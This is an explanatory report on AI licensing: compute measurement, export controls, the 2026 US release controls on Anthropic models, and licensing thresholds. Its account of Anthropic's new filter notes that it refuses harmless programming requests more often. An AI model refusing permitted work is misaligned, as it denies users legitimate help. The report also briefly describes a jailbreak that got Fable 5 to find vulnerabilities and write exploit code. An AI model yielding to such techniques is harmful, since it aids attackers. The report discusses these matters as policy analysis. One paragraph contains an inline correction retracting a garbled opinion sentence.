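# Licensing AI Computing Power, Developers and Users, and Enforcing Common Global Standards

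## What AI licences cover and how computing power is measured

AI licensing requires a company or person to get government permission before supplying large amounts of computing power for AI, developing one of the most capable models, or using such a model. A licence carries conditions, and the government can withdraw it. Computing power, or compute, is relevant to licensing because training and running AI models takes enormous amounts of arithmetic, done on specialised chips that very few companies can make. Governments already license part of this business. For example, US exporters need permission to send advanced AI chips to many countries. Licences to develop or use models are mostly still proposals.

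The models at issue are frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) describes one prominent proposal, a licence to obtain a large amount of compute or to use it for particular purposes. With such a licence, a regulator could act before a dangerous model exists. Critics argue that licences would shut out competitors, centralise power and give established firms a chance to capture the regulator.

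### Licences and their near relatives

People often use "licensing" loosely to mean any duty a government places on AI companies. The table separates the instruments that are easiest to confuse.

| Instrument | How it works | Everyday example | Possible use in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | The authority must agree before the activity starts and can later withdraw its permission | A bar's licence to sell alcohol | Permission to train a frontier model |
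| Registration | Someone gives the authority a name and particulars, and the authority records them | Parents registering a birth | A national list of large chip clusters |
| Disclosure | A company publishes or reports facts about what it does | The ingredients on a packet of biscuits | A published safety plan |
| Certification | An assessor confirms that a product or process meets a standard | An organic label on vegetables | An auditor's finding that a data centre is secure |
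| Export licence | A government lets a controlled item go abroad, change hands there or serve a controlled use | Permission to take an old painting out of the country | Permission to ship AI chips to a foreign data centre |

In practice, certification and registration can also work as licences. Certification does so when the law forbids a sale without a certificate, and registration does so when the registrar can refuse an entry. An export licence is a real licence, but it covers only particular goods and their destinations, so a US company that buys chips for its own US data centre does not need one, whatever it plans to train there.

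### From chip design to user

Before a hypothetical developer can train a chatbot on rented Nvidia chips, Nvidia's engineers must decide what the chips need to do and use design software to turn those requirements into a physical layout. Designing a cutting-edge chip takes a year or longer, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS).

Export law still has some effect here. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that issues and enforces export licences, recognises certain chip designers as "approved" or "authorized". When a factory handles advanced chips from any other designer, BIS presumes they are controlled AI chips. A November 2026 rule narrowed the ways to overcome that presumption, according to law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*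 (2026).

Nvidia sends the chip's layout to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) for manufacture. TSMC's plants print the circuits in layers onto silicon wafers 300 millimetres across, in hundreds of steps. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light to draw features smaller than a virus. TSMC then packages the processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, a fast and expensive type that feeds it data. A government could license or cap production at this stage. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that six would track chips from the point of production.

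Next, a server builder mounts the chips, commonly eight to a machine, and the servers go into racks. Exporting them may require a licence. For the controlled AI chips, BIS requires the applicant to state the shipment's total processing performance, a measure explained below, and to attach a purchase order. BIS generally licenses no more than the quantity on that order. Each licence therefore covers one sale, and a company cannot get licences in advance for buyers it has yet to find.

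The servers go to a compute provider, a company that runs data centres and rents computing power to others or supplies it to its own AI developers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the rental market outside China, and Sastry and colleagues note that most AI developers rent from such companies. A licence for compute providers would apply at this stage. One likely condition is a know-your-customer (KYC) check, a duty to find out who a customer is, who owns it and what it intends to do. Another is attestation, in which a chip uses a built-in key to sign a statement about its identity or the software it is running.

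Our developer now rents several thousand chips for several weeks and trains the model. Training sets the model's weights, the long list of numbers that determine how it responds. A government could require a developer's licence before training starts or before the model is released, and might well want both. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four would have an authority approve training in advance, two include licences for developers or users, and two include know-your-customer (KYC) checks for compute providers.

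The last kind of licence covers users. When a chatbot runs on the developer's servers, the developer can ask customers for a licence and turn away anyone without one. But if the developer releases an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run the model themselves. Running a single copy takes relatively little compute, so a government would struggle even to find the computers involved. The same is true if a model's weights are stolen.

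These licences are poor substitutes for one another because their holders know different things. A compute provider knows who is renting computing power and how much. It may know little about what the customer is computing, and finding out would mean monitoring the customer's work, which raises the privacy problems that Sastry and colleagues point out. The developer knows more about what the model can do, and the user usually knows best what it is being used for.

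### The units, worked through on one H100

Each of these licences needs a rule for who must hold it, and most proposals base that rule on computing power. They usually measure it against Nvidia's H100, a chip released in 2022.

FLOP, short for floating-point operations, is the total number of additions and multiplications in a job, such as a training run. FLOP/s is the number a machine, such as a chip, can do each second.

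An H100 can do about 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, or 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. This is consistent with *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, by the Epoch AI researchers You, Somala and Edelman (2025), which puts Huawei's 910C chip at 1,500 to 1,600 trillion 8-bit operations a second and counts about 600,000 910Cs as equal to 460,000 H100s. One 910C therefore equals about 0.77 of an H100, which puts the H100 at roughly 2,000 trillion operations a second.

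In a day of 86,400 seconds, one H100 at full speed gets through about 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. For comparison, a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. A lone H100 would need nearly 1,600 years to do that much:

10²⁶ ÷ (2 × 10¹⁵) = 5 × 10¹⁰ seconds

A hundred thousand H100s running at full speed would take about six days. Real runs are slower because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. At an average of 40 per cent of full speed, the job would take about two weeks.

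The rate also depends on how precise the numbers are. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from a research organisation that tracks AI trends. An H100 therefore performs only about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. A limit in FLOP/s without a stated precision is ambiguous by a factor of two or more.

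Total processing performance (TPP), the measure in US export controls, deals with this by multiplying the speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the bit length:

- at 8 bits, 2,000 × 8 = 16,000
- at 16 bits, 1,000 × 16 = 16,000

The legal formula instead takes the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions a second, doubles it because each step contains two operations, and multiplies the result by the bit length. For the H100 that is 2 × 1,000 × 8, which is also 16,000. In January 2026 BIS (2026) used a TPP of 21,000 as one of the limits below which it would consider exports to China case by case. The H100 is below this limit. TPPs can be added together, so a server with eight H100s has a TPP of 128,000. The limit of 12,000,000 in the November 2026 rule on remote access corresponds to about 750 H100s.

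A mixed stock of hardware can be measured in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match its computing power. Counting chips alone can be very misleading. Matching one H100 takes one and a half of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, according to an estimate by You and colleagues. Google's newer TPU chips are more powerful than H100s. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts shipments of them in the third quarter of 2026 at about 800,000 units, equivalent to 2 million H100s. The world total had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

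The conversion to H100-equivalents compares top speeds at 8 bits or more, so it doesn't count the extra speed some chips gain from 4-bit numbers, which some AI work now uses. It also leaves out memory and the links between chips, which matter a great deal once a model is in service. Using an index that includes them, Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, against 2.6 times for plain computing capacity. Two data centres with the same number of H100-equivalents may be able to serve very different numbers of users.

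### Why regulators look to chips

A regulator could in principle control AI through its data, algorithms, researchers, finished models or chips. Sastry and colleagues argue that chips are the most practical choice, largely because they are physical objects. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, so it is hard to overlook. Whoever holds a chip can also cut off a user's access to it, which is impossible with an algorithm once it is public. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed.

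Chips can also be counted, but companies mostly keep their sales figures private, so outsiders have to estimate the numbers from revenue, factory capacity and satellite pictures. These estimates can differ widely. You and colleagues found that one analyst firm projected Huawei would make about 800,000 AI chips in 2025, while the US Commerce Department put the figure at 200,000, a gap that may come partly from counting different things. A licence with a duty to report would give the regulator the companies' own records, and I think the case for licensing should include this obvious benefit.

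(Correction: the last sentence above came out garbled. It should read: "A licence with a duty to report would give the regulator the companies' own records.")

The other reason is that few firms make the parts. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of EUV lithography machines. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic, the processor part of the chip, and dominates the advanced packaging that joins it to memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory. Chips designed by Nvidia accounted for over 66 per cent of the AI computing capacity in use in late 2025, according to Epoch AI.

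Some of these bottlenecks are better places for a control than others. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that the four leading US designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD) took nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory in the second half of 2025 and 80 to 85 per cent of TSMC's advanced packaging, but only about 11 per cent of leading-edge logic wafers. Most leading-edge wafers go into phones, PCs and networking equipment. A licence on memory or packaging would therefore mainly affect AI, while one on wafers would also cover many unrelated products.

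The concentration of chip supply is incomplete and may not last. Since US controls restricted its access to TSMC, Huawei has built its chips through a separate manufacturing chain, and it had roughly 6 per cent of the market in 2025. Regulating chips also gives much less control over small-scale use than over training, a particular problem for any plan to license users.

### The position in December 2026

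The United States licenses exports of AI chips, and since 19 November its licensing has also covered some chips in foreign data centres that rent capacity to Chinese companies. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI that centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank. These are mainly disclosure laws, in the terms of the table above.

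No US statute requires a general licence to develop or release a frontier model. But *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the Trump administration's framework for new models, still unpublished in October, a "de facto" licensing system. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft bill that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

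## Choosing between a licence and lighter rules

A licence is the most intrusive way for a government to control AI companies. Lighter options include making developers publish what they do, register, accept audits or pay for damage they cause, and inviting them to join a private inspection scheme. The choice depends mostly on whether anyone could undo the harm, whether a regulator can judge safety beforehand, how many firms the rule would cover, and what people would lose from delay.

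### How the instruments compare

Whether anyone can undo the harm a model does depends a lot on where it runs. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can switch it off within hours, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026, but nobody can do that with an open-weight or stolen model. Switching a model off also doesn't undo a cyberattack already carried out with it. Prior approval is therefore most useful just before a developer publishes the weights of a very capable model.

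| Instrument | Can it prevent harm that nobody can undo? | What must officials know beforehand? | Work if many firms qualify | Delay before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Yes, if the tests catch the danger | What counts as safe enough | Heavy, since every application needs a decision | As long as the review takes |
| Disclosure | Only if someone acts on the information in time | Which facts to ask for | Light, unless officials check the facts | Little |
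| Registration | No, but officials learn whom to watch | Which firms or models matter | Light for each entry | Little |
| Audit | Only if it comes before release and failure has consequences | What auditors should check | Heavy, though outside auditors do much of it | None, unless the law requires the audit first |
| Liability | Only by deterrence | Nothing, since a court decides afterwards | Falls on the courts | None |
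| Opt-in private oversight | Only among developers that join | Which inspectors deserve trust | Falls mostly on the inspectors | Depends on the scheme |

Lighter rules also have problems. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) asked whether the technology and agencies exist to make disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing work, and found problems with all four. A disclosure law may require information that no developer can collect. A register's criteria may exclude the risky models. Audits can be effective, but they are expensive, and auditors need common criteria and independence from the companies they inspect.

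Disclosure also does not guarantee that the practices a company describes are any good. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) called for compulsory transparency reports because the debate about AI's harms lacked data. Three US states now have disclosure laws, but the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation says in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no law yet requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks.

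An advantage of liability is that nobody needs to judge a model in advance. A developer that expects to pay for damage has a reason to be careful. This matters because competition can spread one company's careless habits to the others, as the Washington think tank CNAS (2024) points out. Liability is a weaker deterrent when victims cannot prove which model contributed to an attack, or when the damage would far exceed what the company owns, since a bankrupt developer pays no more for a larger disaster.

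Under opt-in private oversight, a government approves private inspection bodies and developers choose whether to submit to inspection, perhaps in return for some protection from lawsuits. The inspectors may hire specialists and update their rules faster than an agency could. But the most reckless developers can stay out, and inspectors who compete for customers have a reason to be lenient.

The small number of firms building frontier models is a reason to choose a licence, at least for now. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, counts three US companies with a clear lead and at least three others building frontier models. If six companies each released four major models a year, a US regulator would face 24 decisions annually. By comparison, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved 221 medical devices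 containing AI in 2023, according to Guha and colleagues. However, they warn that the number of models meeting any fixed criterion will probably grow as developers learn to do more with less computing power.

### The 2023 case for licensing

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked Congress for an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" (quoted in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer*). Microsoft soon also called for licences, both for large models and for the data centres that host them.

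In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and colleagues (2023) proposed a fuller scheme, with safety standards, ways for regulators to see what developers were doing, and a way to make developers comply. They thought that voluntary certification would probably be too weak, and that government might therefore need the power to punish violations or to license the deployment, and potentially the development, of frontier models.

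A model could cause harm even if its developer hasn't released it, which is a reason to license development as well as release. Guha and colleagues explain that a thief might take the model before release, or it might do damage in a small trial. Its developer might also never release it and use it privately to produce other things. A development licence could therefore require protection against theft and a risk assessment before training starts.

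The same year, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a framework that combined several of the instruments in the table. An independent body would license companies that deployed sophisticated general-purpose models or used AI in high-risk situations. To qualify, a company would register information about its models, test them before deployment, report incidents and accept audits. *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, by the Future of Life Institute and the youth group Encode Justice, supported a tiered federal system of this kind.

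Another Senate bill, from Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham, would have required licences only for platforms with many users and large sales. Guha and colleagues point out that OpenAI was fairly obscure before it released ChatGPT, so a test based on size could miss an important company.

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him days later, and most of the board left. In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024) took this as a sign that self-regulation might not be enough. The paper argued for considering licences throughout a model's life, but Congress adopted none of these schemes.

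### Objections and replies

Established companies can usually afford a licence better than newcomers can, and once licensed, they have a reason to ask for rules that new rivals will struggle to meet. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, argued that restricting who may build advanced models would only benefit incumbents. Guha and colleagues cite a study of 63 new medicines that put the median cost of bringing one to market at $1.141 billion, and other research that linked lobbying by doctors to more licensing in health care.

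A licence that covers only frontier models would fall on companies that already spend heavily on chips, and a start-up adapting a small model would not have to apply. It would do less to limit companies' influence over the regulator, who would deal with the same half-dozen companies year after year and might well hire from them.

Critics sometimes also argue that licensing would be unenforceable. This seems to conflict with the fear that it would crush competition, but both could be true if law-abiding small firms gave up while foreign or secretive ones carried on. Guha and colleagues expect evasion abroad, even if allied countries adopt similar rules.

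A harder problem is that a regulator may not know what to test. Crash tests work because engineers know roughly how people crash cars, but a general-purpose model has no single use for a test to imitate. Carpenter (2024), writing on FDA-style approval for AI, adds that officials would struggle even to define the product, and that nobody can reliably estimate the probability of some harms. Because developers update their models often, the regulator must also decide which updates need a new licence, though the FDA has begun to approve some planned changes to medical devices in advance.

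Officials can reply that they only need to test a model for particular dangers, such as the ability to write working code for a cyberattack, and set licence conditions based on the results. On this view, they don't have to certify the model as safe for every purpose. Switching to audits wouldn't remove the need for good tests. Still, a licence based on poor tests may be worse than none if customers take it as proof of safety.

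Guha and colleagues also doubted whether language models were the right target. They showed that Wikipedia offered pointers on biological weapons similar to those students had got from chatbots in 2023. That comparison is weak evidence about the models of 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's Mythos 5 model as better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws.

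Licensing also worries supporters of open models. Beren (2024), in *Preliminary Thoughts on AI Safety Regulation*, credits open-source work with most of the recent progress in AI safety and would rather develop independent audits than require prior approval. Guha and colleagues note that outside researchers can find faults in a model they can inspect. A high licensing threshold would exempt most open models. But the developer of an open model at the frontier cannot promise to monitor users or withdraw the model later, so a regulator who insists on either condition has in effect refused the licence. The best reason to review such a model before release is that it cannot be withdrawn afterwards.

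Licensing reviews as long as the FDA's would also be too slow for AI models, which developers replace within months. The FDA took a median of 2.8 years to review new drug applications between 1986 and 1992, and 10.1 months for standard applications in 2018, though it may have sped up partly by accepting less evidence. Setting up the agency would itself take months or years, according to a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI.

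AI reviews could be much shorter. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), from a Washington lobbying firm, recounts that in 2026 the Trump administration considered up to 90 days of early government access, some in the industry wanted 14, and the president settled on 30. If a model can find software flaws, even a 30-day wait delays the people who would use it to repair them. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), from a risk-intelligence firm, also warns that US restrictions could help Chinese competitors. Giving selected defenders early access reduces the delay to repairs but does little about the advantage to Chinese competitors.

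The last objection is that a government could use its power of approval to punish opponents or control speech. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, imagines officials first asking for protection against cyberattacks and later asking why a model disagrees with federal policy. Events in the United States in 2026 partly tested this fear, although there was no licensing statute.

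### The US release controls of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had unusually strong hacking abilities. The White House considered licensing the most powerful models, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The Hoover Institution recounts that Trump withdrew an early draft of an executive order because he did not want to obstruct American leadership in AI.

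On 2 June he signed a milder one, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It set up a voluntary system in which developers could give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were covered, using classified tests of hacking ability. The order stated that nothing in this part authorised a mandatory licence for developing or releasing models, and that the order created no new right that a company could enforce in court.

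Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. On the evening of 12 June it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Under the letter, Anthropic needed an individual licence to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and faced civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone.

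Lutnick's stated reason was that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. He gave no technical details. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had received only verbal evidence of a possible "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards.

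The evidence came from Amazon, whose researchers had persuaded Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself and wanted Fable 5 back on sale, but the results still raise the question, for any regulator, of whether the jailbreak gave attackers anything new.

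#### The legal basis

Lutnick relied on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS tell a particular company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military-intelligence users in certain countries. Lawyers call this notice an "is informed" letter, which BIS can send confidentially.

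Neither provision clearly applied. Commerce had never before treated access to a model as an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's client note. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was generally not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to let BIS regulate remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the agency already had the power. Mayer Brown accepts that public reports gave a factual basis for the fear of military use, but it found no precedent for using these grounds to cover every foreign person worldwide.

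Harvard Law Review's blog essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that access to Fable 5 amounts to a "release" of technology under the export regulations, because users receive answers and never see the model's weights. The government could respond that a rival can train its own model on those answers, a technique called distillation. But the regulations already exempt the machine-readable form of a program from the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States, even though engineers can sometimes work back from it to the source code.

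On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. An earlier paper from the Institute for Law & AI, *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, lists the export regulations among the more promising existing powers but concludes that a full licensing system would almost certainly need new legislation.

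#### How the controls ended

Lutnick partly relented on 26 June, exempting a list of approved organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption also covered the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. He cited "significant progress" in daily talks with the company, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place.

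On the same day, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government, after officials asked it to limit the launch. OpenAI complied but objected to the arrangement as a long-term default, RANE reports. The administration cleared a broad launch 12 days later, on 8 July.

Commerce lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refuses harmless programming requests more often. It had also promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if the company broke its promises or circumstances changed (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on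 Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. As of December, there is still no licensing statute to limit how officials hold back a model.

#### Was it abuse?

Conner, writing for the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to "de facto" licensing. He stresses that the Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic since February and had tried to designate it a "supply chain risk". He argues that a president with secret rules could favour a friendly company or give one political party early access to a model. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that usually wants much less regulation than the Center does, also calls the system a disguised licence. It considers the informal system worse than an official procedure because companies can hardly dispute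 a decision.

The record doesn't establish that Lutnick acted out of hostility to Anthropic. There was a real report of a jailbreak, OpenAI also had to limit a launch, and the controls ended after Anthropic changed its safeguards. Conner himself accepts that the action may have been legitimate. But Anthropic received an order, while OpenAI received a request. Without published reasons, outsiders can't tell whether that difference came from the models or from the companies' relations with the government.

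In this episode, officials withdrew a model worldwide without a licensing law, so the potential for abuse is a weaker argument against having one. The episode is also a good reason to be careful about what a law would permit, because a statute would put the power on firmer legal ground and every later administration would inherit it.

### Safeguards for a licensing statute

Before it launches a model, a company should be able to find out what might lose it a licence. Officials have good reason to keep some test questions secret, since attackers could learn from them and developers could train models to pass the tests. But officials can still publish the abilities that concern them, the level that triggers a review and the kind of evidence that counts. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish technical thresholds for all developers under an existing temporary category in its control list.

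Jailbreaks also need a common scale. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a technique on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes and how easy it is to discover. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first measure. A regulator should have its own specialists check such a claim and not leave companies to write the scale alone.

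Deadlines need a rule for what happens when officials miss them. If silence means approval, an overworked agency may let a dangerous model through, but if it means refusal, officials can block a company without defending the decision. One compromise is to treat silence as approval for a model that stays on the developer's servers, and to require explicit approval before anyone publishes the weights of a frontier model. Emergency orders should expire after a short fixed period unless officials renew them with evidence, unlike the June order, which applied "until further notice".

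Officials should also give written reasons at the time they act, with any secret evidence in a separate part for company staff who hold security clearances. This is fairer, and engineers can repair a fault sooner when they know what it is. A public summary of each decision would let outsiders check whether the regulator treats rival companies alike.

Independent technical reviewers would be well suited to hear appeals about disputed facts. For example, specialists could probably test in a few days whether older models can perform the same attack. Courts should decide whether the agency has stayed within its powers and whether a condition is really about safety or is an attempt to control what a model may say. Courts would need to move quickly. The customer sued 11 days into the Fable 5 controls, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

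Conner would also require disclosure to Congress and might let Congress overturn a restriction. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, under a transparent process set by statute. Anthropic would be subject to that process, but it is also an incumbent that might benefit from a licence, so its support doesn't settle whether licensing would lead to regulatory capture.

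## Setting the thresholds that trigger a licence

A threshold usually determines who needs a licence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a comparison between some quantity, such as the number of operations used to train a model, and a fixed value. Anyone above that value faces more scrutiny. Legislators can also base thresholds on the speed of the hardware, the abilities a model shows in tests, or a company's size or spending.

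They also have to decide what the threshold is meant to capture. In 2023 CNAS and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), another Washington research group, held workshops on regulating frontier AI. Toner and Fist, who summarised the discussions, noted that "frontier" could mean either the most advanced models of the day or any model above a certain level of risk. The choice determines whether the threshold should rise or fall over time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes 10²⁶ FLOP as a standard meant to rise, so that it covers only a few systems. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a threshold has to fall, because developers will need less computing power to reach the same dangerous ability.

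Toner and Fist preferred to regulate the most advanced models, because governments most need to understand those. That approach suits a reporting duty. A threshold that falls over time seems better for a licence meant to prevent harm, though it is much harder to administer.

### Four kinds of trigger

Developers have to plan large training runs, so they can estimate the number of operations and apply for a licence before starting. Models trained with more computing power have generally been more capable. Because large runs are expensive, a high threshold automatically exempts small developers. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk.

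Training compute is only a proxy for danger. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, points out that no research identifies 10²⁶ FLOP as the level where catastrophic risk begins. SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024, used that number as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. That threshold would almost certainly have missed OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

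Counting the operations is also hard. A developer may use one model to write training data for another, restart a failed run from a saved copy, or try a technique that doesn't work. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask which of these operations should count, and a developer near the limit has a reason to prefer the lower total. Toner and Fist compare this with American banking, where a duty to report transactions above $10,000 led many customers to split large transactions into smaller ones.

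*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that settles some of these questions. The draft counts the computing power used in every process that adjusts a model's weights, including fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). It uses either the number of operations actually performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. As worded, however, it apparently would not count the computing power used to generate training data.

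A threshold based on hardware speed, in FLOP/s or TPP, suits a licence for compute providers. A regulator can work out a site's speed from the chips installed there, before any training begins. But the same threshold applies whether the chips are training a frontier model or answering customers' questions. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) would use memory and the links between chips only for secondary checks, because they are too complicated and variable for a clear trigger. Scher and colleagues include memory in their definition and would require monitoring of any cluster that exceeds either the speed of 16 H100s or their combined memory of 1,280 gigabytes.

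A trigger based on demonstrated capability comes closest to what regulators care about. Scher and colleagues would prefer it, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Test results therefore come too late to trigger a licence for training, but they can trigger one for release. The voluntary US scheme of June 2026 uses this kind of trigger.

Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a capability trigger gives developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities. Compulsory testing above some amount of training compute would be one remedy. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief from the campaign group ControlAI, would ban certain abilities, such as unauthorised self-copying, even in models too small to need a licence.

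#### Company-based triggers

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the developer as a whole. Their sample text covers any company or person that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Only research aimed at broadly capable models counts, so the text would not cover a firm that works only on image classification. Regulators could check past spending in a company's accounts, and spending changes more slowly than the technology. Regulators would also not need to decide when an updated model counts as a new one.

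The main advantage of applying thresholds to companies rather than models is that they can cover risks that have little to do with any one model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might also combine dozens of small models, each below the compute threshold, into a system as dangerous as a large one.

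A company could try to stay below a spending threshold by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have tests for treating related firms as one, and that evasion would be easy to spot among so few developers. They acknowledge that they have no good answer for dangerous models from companies well behind the frontier. A spending threshold would also miss a cheap model built by adapting someone else's expensive one. Such a threshold is better suited to rules about how a large company runs itself than to deciding which models need approval.

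### Limits in four international proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten collected the limits in four proposed international agreements: the papers by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Scher and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, an essay by Aguirre (2025) that argues against building autonomous AI smarter than people. The table separates the levels at which an activity would be illegal from those at which it would need a licence or monitoring.

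| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Hardware prohibited above | Training licensed or monitored above | Hardware licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for further training of an existing model | No figure | 10²² FLOP (monitored) | 16 H100s (monitored) |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10²⁵ FLOP (licensed) | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (licensed) |
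| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 10²⁵ FLOP (licensed) | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (licensed) |

The first row is debatable, because Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁵ FLOP as an example of an initial ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny, which is milder than a ban. The monitoring in the second row is in practice a licence, since inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve each run in writing. Miotti and colleagues would also require a licence for changes that make an existing model more capable, however little computing power they take.

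The prohibition thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand, mainly because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. Scher and colleagues set theirs just below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in 2025. They wanted a buffer against better algorithms. ControlAI's plan for a US regulator uses the same two licensing thresholds as Miotti and colleagues, 10²⁵ FLOP and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

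### From hardware to training time

To compare a hardware limit with a training limit, divide the operations in the run by the speed the hardware actually achieves. At 16 bits, an H100 has a top speed of 989 trillion operations a second, so a site with 10¹⁷ FLOP/s has about 100 of them. If the chips average 40 per cent of full speed, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes nearly eight years:

10²⁵ ÷ (10¹⁷ × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10⁸ seconds

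The US limit of 12,000,000 TPP on remote access works the same way. At the H100's exact TPP of 15,824, it equals about 760 chips. Dividing 12,000,000 by 16 bits gives a speed of 750,000 trillion operations a second, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. At 40 per cent of that speed, the same run takes just over a year.

| Hardware limit | Approximate number of H100s | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
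| Scher and colleagues' limit | 16 | 5 years | 50 years |
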